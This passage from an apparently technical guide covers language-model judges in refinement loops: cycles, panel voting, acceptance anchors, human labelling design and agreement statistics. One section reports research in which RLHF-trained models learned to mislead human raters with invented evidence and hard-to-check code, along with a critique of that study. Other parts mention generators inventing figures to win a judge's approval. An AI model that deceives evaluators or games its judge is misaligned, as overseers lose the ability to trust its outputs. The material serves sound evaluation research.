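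Unlike fixed scores, direct comparisons can make a loop cycle through the same versions. Hamm and Zhang illustrate this with three versions and three criteria. Here is their example applied to the essay, with scores out of 10.

| | Evidence | Objections | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Version A** | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| **Version B** | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| **Version C** | 6 | 3 | 9 |

Suppose the judge prefers whichever version is better on more criteria. B beats A on objections and style, so B replaces A. C beats B on evidence and style, so C replaces B. If the generator then produces A again, A beats C on evidence and objections, and the loop is back where it started. The judge applied its rule correctly, and every step looked like an improvement. All three versions average 6, so a rule requiring a higher average would have rejected both B and C. The same pattern can occur in elections, where it is called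 the Condorcet paradox.

Language-model judges produce such cycles. *Who can we trust?* (2026) calls them pervasive in comparisons by language models, and *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found them both when the compared models were similar in strength and when they differed widely. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), asking judges to reason before choosing made their pairwise choices more accurate but also produced more cycles.

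Scoring each version once and storing the score prevents cycles, because a score that rises with every acceptance can't return to an earlier value. If the loop rescores the incumbent every round, noise can bring cycles back, so the loop also needs a minimum margin for acceptance.

### A panel that can choose "no change"

In *Autoreason*, SHL0MS and Hermes Agent (2026) designed a loop in which leaving the text alone is always an option. They argue that a model asked to find faults will usually report some even in a good text, and that a model asked to revise rarely declines.

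In each round, a critic first lists problems in the incumbent without suggesting fixes. An author model then writes a revision in response. A third model call receives the incumbent and the revision under random labels and combines their strongest parts into a synthesis. Three judges then rank the incumbent, the revision and the synthesis, also under random labels and in random order. Every role uses a fresh model call with no memory of earlier rounds, so the judges get no information about which text is newest. This guards against the effect of revision labels described earlier, which *BiasScope* (2026) calls refinement-aware bias.

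The loop combines the rankings with a Borda count, which gives 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third. Suppose the judges rank the three essays as follows.

| | Incumbent | Revision | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge 1** | 2 points | 1 point | 3 points |
| **Judge 2** | 3 points | 1 point | 2 points |
| **Judge 3** | 2 points | 3 points | 1 point |
| **Total** | 7 | 5 | 6 |

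Each essay got one first-place vote, so counting only first places would give a tie. The Borda count keeps the incumbent because no judge ranked it last. The incumbent also wins if the points are tied.

The loop stops when the incumbent wins two rounds in a row. SHL0MS and Hermes Agent checked this choice on 17 runs. Stopping after one win was usually too early, because a later version replaced the incumbent in 94 per cent of runs when the loop continued. All the runs reached two wins in a row, after an average of 3.9 rounds, but only 13 reached three. Longer runs didn't necessarily produce better texts. On one task, a panel of seven judges preferred the version from round 15, where the rule would have stopped the loop, to the version from round 25 by six votes to one.

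*Autoreason* did well with Claude Sonnet 4 on five business-writing tasks, such as drafting a remote-work policy. Panels of seven judges gave its final texts an average of 27.8 points out of 35, compared with 22.4 for a loop that critiqued and revised for 15 rounds with no rule for rejecting revisions. *Autoreason* came first on three of the five tasks.

*Autoreason* also used about six model calls per round, while the simpler methods used about one. When SHL0MS and Hermes Agent allowed for this on one task, *Autoreason* scored 15 out of 21. The ungated loop scored 16 after 15 rounds but 11 after 90 rounds, which took about as many calls as *Autoreason*. On that task, the gate helped mainly by stopping a long run from damaging the text.

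The method failed on an open-ended task with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The incumbent won only 6 of 50 rounds, mostly because the judges kept preferring the synthesis, and the final text came last of five. Requiring a lead of at least two points made the loop stop after 15 rounds, but the result scored only 23 out of 49, compared with 43 for the ungated loop. Adding a model to check each judge's ranking for length bias didn't help, because the added model kept confirming the rankings. SHL0MS and Hermes Agent conclude that each choice was reasonable individually, but that the text drifted over many rounds in a way that could not be detected from any single comparison.

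The result reversed when the task was more constrained. When Sonnet 4.6 had to write a 500-word pitch from eight fixed facts, *Autoreason* came first with 30 points out of 35, and it came first on two of three constrained tasks. The constraints probably gave the text less room to drift, although these tasks may also have been easier to judge.

There is no human evaluation of these texts. The *Autoreason* repository includes blinded samples and a rubric for human raters, but no results from them. Anthropic's language models did the writing and almost all the judging, so a loop that selects texts its judges like has an advantage when similar judges do the final scoring. The programming results show independently whether the answers work, but they don't test the acceptance rule, because that version of *Autoreason* replaced the panel with structured analysis and test results.

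A panel's results also depend on its voting rule. In Jain and colleagues' test, a majority vote of the 14 judges rejected only 19.2 per cent of the invalid feedback. When any four judges could veto an output, the panel rejected 30.9 per cent of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5 per cent of the valid feedback. Even then, it missed more than two-thirds of the invalid feedback, and adding judges can't correct errors that most of them share.

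### Limiting what the judge can overrule

A loop can also require evidence before the judge's preference overrides a default. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) tested this rule in *When the Judge Should Not Decide* by choosing among existing answers, without a revision loop. A model with 3 billion parameters wrote four answers to each of 30 questions that required facts from several documents. The judge, DeepSeek-R1-7B, was also small.

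When the judge had full authority to choose the answer, it was right on 3 of the 30 questions. Taking the most common answer (majority vote) gave 6 correct results, and taking the first answer gave 4. In two larger tests, the judge beat majority vote by 56.8 to 55.8 per cent on 500 maths problems and by 15.67 to 15.33 per cent, or one question, on 300 document questions. These results suggest that the judge added very little, and the 30 questions alone can't show that it was harmful.

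Zhang, Goel and Ahmad propose a rule that starts from the most common answer. The judge's choice replaces it only if that choice appears word for word in the documents and the most common answer does not. If neither appears, a separately derived answer that does appear can replace the most common one. With the same judge, the rule got 8 of the 30 questions right. It kept the most common answer for 22 questions and never replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

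The judge scored 16.7 percentage points below this rule, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.3 to 30.0 points. That interval is very wide, and a stricter test did not rule out chance as the cause of the gap (p = 0.0625). The interval also doesn't apply to the comparison between the judge and majority vote. A refinement loop could keep the incumbent by default and let the judge replace it only by citing a specific passage or test result.

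### Checking every criterion separately

The strictest rules require a candidate to pass on each criterion, so a large gain on one can't offset a loss on another. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) uses such a rule for translating ordinary mathematics into a form a proof checker can read. If a candidate does as well as the incumbent on the proof check, the loop keeps it only if it removes at least one fault found by the language-model judges and adds no new one.

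Judges can be inconsistent, so a fault in the candidate may seem new only because the judge missed it in the incumbent. The loop therefore judges the incumbent again and ignores any fault that the judge now finds in both. A candidate that gets further with the proof checker replaces the incumbent even if the judges find new faults, because the proof checker is more reliable.

A rule that forbids any loss would reject many useful revisions, so *TAME* allows a small one. It accepts a candidate only if both of these conditions hold:

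- candidate's average − incumbent's average ≥ τ
- candidate's score on criterion *c* ≥ anchor for *c* − η, for every criterion *c*

Here τ is the margin and η is the tolerance, the largest measured loss the rule allows on any one criterion. The anchor is the baseline for that loss. It can be the incumbent's score, the score at the start of the run, or the best score of any version accepted so far.

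Small losses can add up when the tolerance is measured from the incumbent's score. Suppose an essay starts with 0.80 for evidence and 0.40 for style, the tolerance for a drop in either score is 0.05, and the average must rise by a margin of at least 0.01. If each revision lowers evidence by 0.05 and raises style by 0.07, the average rises by 0.01 and both conditions hold. After five such revisions, evidence has fallen to 0.55. With these settings, a criterion can lose as much as 0.70 in 14 revisions.

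If the anchor is the starting score, the evidence score may never fall below 0.75, so the rule accepts the first revision and rejects the second. Anchoring to the best score reached is stricter, because if evidence rises to 0.90, later versions must score at least 0.85. When the scores are estimates with an error of up to ε, the true score can fall below either fixed anchor by at most η + 2ε, however many revisions the loop accepts.

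*ReForge* (He et al., 2026) applies a similar rule to software that chooses the quality of streamed video. A new version must raise the average across all networks by at least 0.01, and its result on each network must be no more than 0.01 below the best result on that network from any version used so far.

Hamm and Zhang tested the anchors by having Qwen3-4B edit one prompt that had to work for six categories of maths problem. They ran each rule 15 times, with 50 decisions per run, and used a program to check the answers. They counted a category as lost if its score fell more than 0.2 below its starting level in any version the loop accepted.

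| Rule | Runs that lost a category | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Keep if better | 7 of 15 | 0.44 |
| Margin on the average only | 6 of 15 | 0.40 |
| Anchor at the incumbent | 0 of 15 | 0.34 |
| Anchor at the start | 0 of 15 | 0.37 |
| Anchor at the best score | 0 of 15 | 0.34 |

Thirteen of the 30 runs without an anchor lost a category, but none of the 30 runs with a starting or best-score anchor did. In one run, a single edit raised the average score from 0.39 to 0.61 while the score for simple geometry fell from 0.29 to 0.08.

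The anchor at the incumbent also prevented losses here, but these runs accepted only about four edits each, so small losses had little chance to add up. In longer simulations where gains in one category often hurt another, the incumbent anchor lost a category in 20 to 58 per cent of runs, compared with less than 1 per cent for the fixed anchors.

Fixed anchors aren't always worth using. All 13 runs that lost a category had recovered by the final prompt. Those losses would not have harmed a loop that delivers only its last version, like the essay loop, and preventing them would have meant giving up some improvement. The anchors matter more when every accepted version goes straight into use, or when one criterion is a safety requirement. The best-score anchor can also halt a loop if every useful revision reverses part of an earlier gain.

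All of *TAME*'s guarantees apply to the measured score, so they don't correct for errors in the judge. If the essay's judge rewards invented statistics, a margin ensures that the measured score keeps rising, and an anchor protects the evidence score that those statistics helped to earn. Hamm and Zhang show that if the measured score can differ from the intended one by up to β, the possible loss on a criterion grows by 2β. With a tolerance of 0.05 and a judge that may be wrong by 0.10, a criterion could therefore lose 0.25 by the intended standard, before any sampling error. If the judge's bias is unknown, the guarantee sets no limit on the real loss.

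## Collecting the human judgements that the judge is checked against

To measure a judge's bias, a developer needs to compare its judgements with human ones. The human judgements also contain errors, and even careful annotators may judge something other than what the user cares about.

### Intent, rubric and rating

The human standard can be what the user wants (the intent), the written criteria (the rubric), or what people choose when they see the texts (the ratings). Suppose the user in the essay example wants to win over the town's shopkeepers, and the rubric requires a named source for every figure. The loop has produced three drafts. Draft A addresses the shopkeepers' main worry, deliveries, but gives one figure without a source. Draft B has a source for every figure but hardly mentions shops. Draft C has the liveliest ending. The user would choose A, B scores highest on the rubric,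 and a panel of readers picks C. No judge can match all three standards, so the developer has to decide which standard the judge should predict.

A rubric can fail to capture what its writer meant. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine developers set up checks for a model that lists the people and organisations named in tweets. All nine wanted a rule against hashtags, but one wanted the model to ignore #Nike completely, while another was happy for it to list Nike without the # symbol. Both got the same automatic check for the symbol, which matched the second person's grades but not the first's. Ratings can also differ from what the rater believes. A third participant twice mentioned marking an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

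Only the user can say what the work is for. A domain expert can judge better than the user whether it meets professional standards. Crowd raters, people recruited online without special knowledge, can show which draft ordinary readers prefer, but they are unreliable judges of whether a figure is correct.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) compared the criteria that experts, lay users and five language models wrote for tasks in nutrition and maths teaching. Experts concentrated on facts and on preventing misconceptions, while lay users concentrated on presentation and ease of use. The models mostly wrote procedural checks of the immediate instructions. Experts also added criteria when they saw errors in an output, and lay users added them when they saw gaps, but the models did neither. A developer who lets a model write the rubric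 should therefore have an expert read some outputs and add any missing criteria.

### Criteria drift

People also change their criteria while they grade, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Their participants all had experience building products with language models. Each spent up to 40 minutes with EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, collects thumbs-up or thumbs-down grades, and picks the automatic checks that best fit those grades. The outputs came from running GPT-3.5-Turbo on 100 tweets.

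Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they accepted outputs in which most items were proper nouns. Some participants went back and changed earlier grades, and one said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

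A rubric fixed before the loop starts can only cover faults that someone has already thought of, and the generator may introduce new faults in response to the judge's feedback. The 18 per cent rise in takings is an example, if the generator invented it. Loosening a criterion is harder to interpret than adding one, because the rater may have realised that the original rule was too strict or may have got used to the model's mistakes.

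One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. For a refinement loop, that pilot batch should include late revisions as well as first drafts, because they may have different faults. If the rubric changes after labelling begins, raters need to regrade the earlier items so that all the labels follow the same standard.

Nine people in one short session can't show how common drift is or whether it eventually stops. Shankar and colleagues doubt that it would stop, because the criteria depended on the outputs that participants saw. Szymanski and colleagues also found drift when they asked the same people for criteria twice, first after reading only the prompt and again after reading the outputs. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), however, experts who had written criteria for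 a chatbot made no major structural changes to them after using the chatbot. The development team had briefed them on the project's goals and on how a judge would use the criteria, which may have helped keep the criteria stable.

Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments*, observed 15 practitioners carrying out 131 evaluations with a language-model judge. The practitioners made their criteria more specific or more general, and sometimes changed their own judgements. The tool showed the judge's verdict and explanation next to the result the person had expected. Anyone collecting labels should hide the judge's verdict from the labellers, because if they move towards it, agreement rises even though the judge hasn't improved.

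### Labels that go out of date

Standards can also shift over months, even when the rubric stays the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. It used only votes on models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. Voters rated both answers bad in an average of 17.1 per cent of votes, and this share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Voters tracked by network address became harsher, so new voters don't explain the whole rise.

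People's preferences between models were much more stable. Among votes where people picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. A judgement that B is better than A is therefore more likely to hold a year later than a label of "acceptable", whose meaning may have changed.

Individual raters are less consistent than these averages suggest. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers scored a research idea out of 10, then scored it again a median of 23 days later without knowing that it would reappear. The two sets of scores agreed only moderately (a reliability of 0.59, where 1 is perfect). One person's score had to change by about 4.4 points to clearly exceed noise.

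Between the two rounds, Zhang, Wang and Chen tuned a language-model evaluator to the first ratings and used it to select AI-generated ideas. These scored 0.29 points higher than the previous selection, but the unchanged idea's score rose by 0.44 points. After the researchers subtracted each rater's drift, the difference was −0.16 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.77 to 0.45. They conclude that the gain disappeared, but the interval includes a real gain of 0.29.

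Including the same unchanged item in every batch of labels is still a useful precaution, because a rise in its score shows that raters have become more generous. Chen and colleagues similarly used the trend on pairs of other unchanged models to correct each model's votes. This cut the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points.

### When more than one rating is defensible

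A rater may find two answers to the same question equally reasonable, perhaps because the instructions are vague or some context is missing. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Most labelling tasks still make the rater pick one answer (forced choice). The alternative is to have the rater mark every answer that could reasonably apply (a response set).

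Suppose 100 people answer the question "Is this draft too hostile to drivers?", and a developer runs two judges 100 times each on the same question.

| | Only yes is reasonable | Only no is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Yes under forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 10 | 60 | 30 | 25 |
| **Judge A** | 10 | 60 | 30 | 40 |
| **Judge B** | 25 | 75 | 0 | 25 |

Under forced choice, the 30 people who could defend either answer split evenly between yes and no. With the 10 who could defend only yes, that makes 25 yeses. Judge B also gives 25 yeses, so it appears to match the people perfectly. Judge A's response sets match the people's exactly, but it looks worse because it picks yes whenever both answers are reasonable, which gives 40 yeses.

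Suppose the user wants to reject any draft that at least 30 per cent of readers could reasonably call too hostile. Forty of the 100 people included yes in their response sets, so the loop should reject this draft. Judge A also reaches 40 and would reject it, but judge B reaches only 25 and would accept it.

Guerdan and colleagues measure the difference by summing the squared gaps between how often people and the judge include each answer. The result is 0 for judge A and (0.25 − 0.40)² + (0.75 − 0.90)² = 0.045 for judge B. No statistic based only on forced choices could detect this difference, because people and judge B made identical forced choices from different response sets.

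Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the usual validation method could select a judge that performed up to 31 per cent worse than the one their method selected. In a version of the study with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first at judging toxic comments and Mistral Small seventh when validated with forced-choice ratings, but Mistral Small ranked first when validated with response sets.

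These comparisons are partly simulated. The datasets contained only forced choices from people, so Guerdan and colleagues tried a range of assumptions about how often someone who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. When they assumed this happened less than about 20 to 30 per cent of the time, the best forced-choice measure did nearly as well as their own. The 31 per cent figure is the largest gap they found, and a typical project may lose much less.

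The simplest remedy is to add a clearly defined option, such as "maybe" for cases where both yes and no are reasonable. A developer who already has forced-choice labels can collect both kinds of rating on a small subset. In the experiments, 100 items rated both ways were enough to recover most of the benefit.

### A labelling design for revisions

To check a gate, a developer can show raters the incumbent and the candidate from one round and ask which one does what the user wants better. Raters also need the assignment, a short statement of the user's aim and any source material. The table lists the main precautions.

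| Precaution | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|
| Put the two versions in random order | A habit of favouring the first text helps the same version every time |
| Hide round numbers, filenames and marked changes | Raters assume that the later version is better |
| Allow "no difference" | Guesses enter the data as preferences |
| Use several raters for each pair | One careless or unusual rater decides the label |
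| Show each rater only one round of any text | Raters recognise the newer draft or fill its gaps from memory |

The last precaution takes some planning. Four essays with four rounds each make 16 essay-round pairs, which can be divided among four groups of raters. The first group judges round one of essay A, round two of B, round three of C and round four of D. Each later group moves one round along, returning to round one after round four. With five raters in each group, 20 people make 80 judgements, and nobody sees two rounds of the same essay. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used a similar rule in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Each rater saw a question only once, because a second encounter might make it easier to judge, and nobody told the raters which model had produced an answer.

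The instructions should define "no difference", for instance as meaning that the rater could defend choosing either version. A pair of excellent versions and a pair of terrible ones can both get this label, so raters should also answer a separate question about whether each version is good enough to use.

Several raters are more reliable than one if their mistakes are independent. Ignoring ties, if each rater picks the better version 70 per cent of the time, the majority vote of three raters is right 78 per cent of the time, and that of five raters 84 per cent. The developer should also keep the individual votes, because a three-to-two split is much weaker evidence than a unanimous vote, and agreement statistics should account for the difference.

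The sample should also include candidates the loop rejected. If raters see only accepted revisions, nobody can calculate how many improvements the judge rejected.

### When the text misleads the raters

These precautions don't help if the text itself persuades people of something false. Wen and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to earn high scores from an automatic stand-in for human raters. They used two small models with 7 billion parameters each, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to check each answer, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to check each program.

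Raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs after the models were trained, although correctness barely improved. They accepted 65 per cent of wrong answers in one version of the question task, up from 41 per cent, and 48 per cent of wrong programs, up from 30 per cent. The trained models invented convincing evidence for wrong answers. Their programs were hard to read and often passed the few tests that raters tried.

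Adding raters makes this kind of error worse. If five people each have a 65 per cent chance of accepting a wrong answer, and their decisions are independent, a majority accepts it 76 per cent of the time.

Misled raters can also make a bad judge look accurate. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are wrong, and raters accept all the correct answers and 26 of the wrong ones. A judge that accepts exactly the same answers agrees with the raters on all 100, while a judge that makes no mistakes agrees with them on only 74.

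In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in how Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model. The scoring model was not given the passage, so it could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. The model being trained was given so little of the passage that it could not have worked out the answer in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases. Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three experiments with full passages, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, with no sign of reward hacking. They did not repeat the human study.

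This criticism casts doubt on how often ordinary training would produce such wrong answers, but not on the finding that people accepted more of the wrong answers. But a refinement loop has the same fault if its judge doesn't see the source.

Human evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) also relied on appearances. They tended to treat the number of sources in a chatbot's answer as a sign of credibility, whether or not the sources were genuine or relevant. They also confused correctness with depth. They became more familiar with the criteria over two rounds, but not necessarily more accurate.

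If experts are used, their expertise has to cover the claim in question. The students in Wen and colleagues' study knew Python and still accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. For the town-centre essay, a transport planner would probably question the 18 per cent rise in takings sooner than a professional editor would.

Access to the source helps only if raters have time to use it. In Wen and colleagues' study, raters had the whole passage but only three minutes to check an answer against nearly 4,000 words. The answer key came from groups of three to five readers with no time limit, so careful readers could find the right answers. But those readers didn't have a model arguing for the wrong option, so the comparison doesn't show how well extra time protects against persuasion. A developer can save raters time by asking about one claim at a time and showing them the relevant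 part of the source. The generator should not choose that part, because the models in the study picked out fragments that seemed to support wrong answers.

Outcome checks depend least on anyone's impression. In a pilot by Wen and colleagues, programmers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the benchmark had an average of 34. The benchmark's tests exposed faults in programs that had passed every test the programmers wrote. There is no such test for whether an essay is persuasive, but someone can look up the takings figure.

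It therefore makes sense to collect factual labels and preferences separately. A person with the sources and enough time checks the claims, and other people compare the drafts as readers. The user decides beforehand whether a false claim outweighs the readers' preference. If it does, a draft with an invented figure counts as worse even if every reader preferred it, and a judge that accepts that draft has made a mistake.

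## Measuring agreement between the judge and people

Once a sample has both human labels and the judge's verdicts, the developer has to summarize how well they agree in a few numbers. Each of the usual statistics can make a bad judge look good. They are also computed as if the human labels were correct, even where a rater was forced to choose between two answers that seemed equally reasonable.

### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

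Percentage agreement is the share of items on which the judge and a person give the same label. This measure is misleading when most items deserve the same label. Suppose people would accept 93 of 100 revisions and the judge accepts all 100. The two agree 93 per cent of the time, even though the judge doesn't distinguish good revisions from bad ones.

Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance. Chance agreement is what two raters would reach if each kept their own proportions of yes and no labels but assigned them at random.

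κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge that accepts everything has a chance agreement of 1 × 0.93 + 0 × 0.07 = 0.93, which equals its observed agreement, so its kappa is 0.

The judge in *Edit Recommendation* also agreed with a person on 93 of 100 items, but on a balanced sample. The judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, decided whether a predicted edit request matched the one the user sent. A single annotator, who could not see the verdicts, agreed with it on 46 of the 50 pairs it had called matches and 47 of the 50 it had not. The judge answered yes 50 times and the annotator 49 times, so chance agreement was 0.50 × 0.49 + 0.50 × 0.51 = 0.50, and kappa was (0.93 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.86.

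Kappa also changes with the mix of items, even if the judge's error rates stay the same.

| Judge | Share of good items | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on 93% of good and 93% of bad items | 50% | 93% | 0.86 |
| Right on 93% of good and 93% of bad items | 93% | 93% | 0.62 |
| Accepts everything | 93% | 93% | 0 |

A fall in kappa from 0.86 to 0.62 may therefore mean only that the second sample had fewer bad items. Human raters show the same effect. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked answers from five models as correct or incorrect. Pairs of physicians agreed on 89.1 per cent of the answers from Gemma 3 4B and 82.9 per cent of those from Gemma 3 27B, but kappa was lower for the smaller model (0.62 against 0.66). Only 13.6 per cent of the smaller model's answers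 were correct, so two physicians would often have agreed by chance.

Some researchers also report an adjusted kappa that fixes chance agreement at one half, which makes it 2 × agreement − 1. It is 0.86 in every row of the table, including the row for the judge that accepts everything, so unlike kappa it doesn't distinguish that judge from the others. Publishing the four counts behind the statistic avoids this problem, because readers can then calculate kappa, sensitivity and specificity.

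### Krippendorff's alpha

Kappa measures agreement between two raters who labelled the same items. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among any number of raters and allows for missing ratings.

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha can also weight some disagreements more heavily than others. When physicians rated questions as easy, medium or hard, Philipp and colleagues gave a disagreement between easy and hard four times the weight of one between neighbouring levels. Alpha was only 0.21 for difficulty, compared with 0.60 for whether an answer was correct.

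Alpha can be high for a group of raters that includes the judge even if the judge is unreliable. Suppose nine people agree perfectly on a balanced set of yes-or-no items, and the judge picks each answer at random. The ten raters form 45 pairs. Nine of those pairs include the judge and disagree half the time, so overall disagreement is 10 per cent. Chance disagreement is 50 per cent, which makes alpha 0.8. A developer has to compare alpha with and without the judge to learn anything about it.

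### Rank correlation, mean absolute error and bias

For a judge that gives scores, rank correlation measures how closely its ordering of texts matches people's. Spearman's coefficient is the correlation between the two sets of ranks. Kendall's is the share of text pairs that the judge and people order the same way minus the share they order differently, so it doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are. Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between the judge's score and the human score. Bias is the average of the judge's score minus the human score, so it shows whether the judge is generous or harsh overall.

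Here are invented scores for four drafts.

| | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 | Draft 4 | Rank correlation | Mean absolute error | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | | | |
| **Judge A** | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 2 | +2 |
| **Judge B** | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Judge C** | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 0.45 | 1 | 0 |

Judge A would make a perfect gate because it always scores the better draft higher, but as a final evaluator it would overstate every result by two points. Judge B has no bias because its errors cancel out, but it would choose the worse draft every time. Judge C has the smallest error because its scores stay near the middle of the scale, but it doesn't distinguish draft 1 from draft 3.

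An overall bias may also hide different biases on different criteria. *MeditronFO* (2026) scored a model on HealthBench, a benchmark in which physicians wrote criteria for answers to health questions, and compared the results with scores that OpenAI had obtained with another judge. The new judge's score was 6.4 points lower on one set of criteria but higher on the other two, so no single correction could make the two judges' scores comparable.

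### Sampling error

All these statistics are estimates from a sample. If a judge agrees with people on 85 of 100 items, the 95 per cent interval is roughly

0.85 ± 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 100) = 0.85 ± 0.07,

so the judge's true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 78 to 92 per cent. Halving the interval takes four times as many items. In *Edit Recommendation*, the interval for 93 agreements in 100 ran from 86 to 97 per cent, and the interval for kappa from 0.76 to 0.96.

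A sample this small often can't show which of two judges is better. Suppose one judge agrees with people on 85 items and the other on 80. On 15 items, only one of them agrees with people: the first judge on 10 and the second on 5. A split at least that uneven would happen about 30 per cent of the time if the judges were equally good.

The calculation also assumes that the items are independent. Ten revisions of one essay are not independent, because a judge that misreads the essay's argument may get all ten wrong. To allow for this, a developer can estimate the interval by resampling whole essays with all their revisions and ratings. Philipp and colleagues did the equivalent with exam questions, keeping each question's ratings together.

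### The Alternative Annotator Test

None of these numbers is enough to decide whether the judge can stand in for a person. Any cut-off, such as a kappa of 0.6, is arbitrary, because some tasks are harder to agree on than others. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that uses the human raters as the standard. It needs at least three people who have all rated the same items.

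The test first leaves out one person, *j*, and measures how well the judge and that person each match everyone else. For labels, the score on item *i* is the share of the remaining people who gave the same label:

S(judge, *i*, *j*) = (remaining people who agree with the judge) ÷ (remaining people)

S(person *j*, *i*, *j*) = (remaining people who agree with person *j*) ÷ (remaining people)

For numerical ratings, S is the root mean squared difference from the other people's ratings, with a minus sign so that higher is better.

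Suppose raters 1 and 2 prefer the candidate, rater 3 sees no difference, and the judge prefers the candidate. With rater 3 left out, the judge agrees with both raters 1 and 2 and scores 1, while rater 3 agrees with neither and scores 0. With rater 1 left out, the judge and rater 1 each agree with rater 2 but not rater 3, so both score 0.5.

The second step counts how often each side does at least as well as the other, with ties counting for both:

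ρ(judge) = share of items where S(judge) ≥ S(person *j*)

ρ(person) = share of items where S(person *j*) ≥ S(judge)

If rater 1 is closer to the other raters on 20 of 100 items, the judge is closer on 15, and they tie on 65, then ρ(judge) is 0.80 and ρ(person) is 0.85.

The third step is a statistical test with an allowance, ε, for the cost of hiring people. The judge beats person *j* if the data support

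ρ(judge) > ρ(person) − ε.

For each item, let *d* be 1 if only the person did at least as well, −1 if only the judge did, and 0 for a tie. The test statistic is

*t* = (average of *d* − ε) ÷ (*s* ÷ √*n*),

where *s* is the standard deviation of *d* and *n* is the number of items. A strongly negative *t* favours the judge. In the example, the average of *d* is 0.05 and *s* is 0.59. With ε at 0.2, *t* is −2.5 and the *p*-value is about 0.006, so the judge beats rater 1. With ε at 0.1, *t* is −0.8 and it doesn't.

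The last step repeats this for every person, corrects the *p*-values for running several tests (by the Benjamini–Yekutieli method), and calculates the winning rate:

ω = (people the judge beats) ÷ (all the people)

The judge passes if ω is at least 0.5.

A judge can therefore pass even if it is somewhat worse than the people it replaces. Rater 1 lost to the judge despite being closer to the other raters more often. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd raters, because experts cost more to replace. In their experiments, nearly every model passed when ε was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05. A developer should choose the value before seeing the results, and a small one is arguably better in a refinement loop, where each mistake carries over into later drafts.

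Calderon and colleagues recommend comparing judges by the average of ρ(judge) over all the people, which doesn't depend on ε. When the judgements are labels, this average reaches 1 for a judge that always gives the majority answer.

They tried six models from 2024 or earlier on ten datasets. At least one model passed on each dataset except MT-Bench, with some form of prompting. In MT-Bench, three experts compared conversations with different models, which is among the closest of the ten tasks to what a gate does. The judges that passed usually needed 50 to 100 items with ε at 0.2, and about 100 to 150 with ε at 0.1.

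A judge can still do well on the test because most of the human labels are the same. In one dataset of summaries, people gave 89 per cent of them the top score for consistency. Mistral 7B also gave mostly top scores and passed on that criterion. Yet across the dataset's four criteria, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with human scores. Calderon and colleagues treat the shared tendency to give top scores as real alignment that correlation misses, but a judge that gave every summary a 5 would benefit in the same way. They offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight, and they advise testing each criterion separately.

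Weak human raters also make the test easier to pass, so a result means little unless the developer reports how well the raters agreed with one another.

### When different people rate different items

In the labelling design for revisions described earlier, each rater sees only one round of any essay. The Alternative Annotator Test requires raters who rate everything, so it doesn't apply here. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It needs at least three human ratings per item but doesn't use the raters' identities.

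It repeats the following steps several hundred times:

1. Draw a random sample of items, with repeats allowed, as large as the original set.
2. Draw *k* human ratings for each item, usually three, and calculate alpha for this human panel.
3. Replace one rating per item with the judge's, and calculate alpha for the mixed panel.
4. Subtract the human alpha from the mixed alpha and add a margin of 0.1 × (3 ÷ *k*) × (1 − human alpha).

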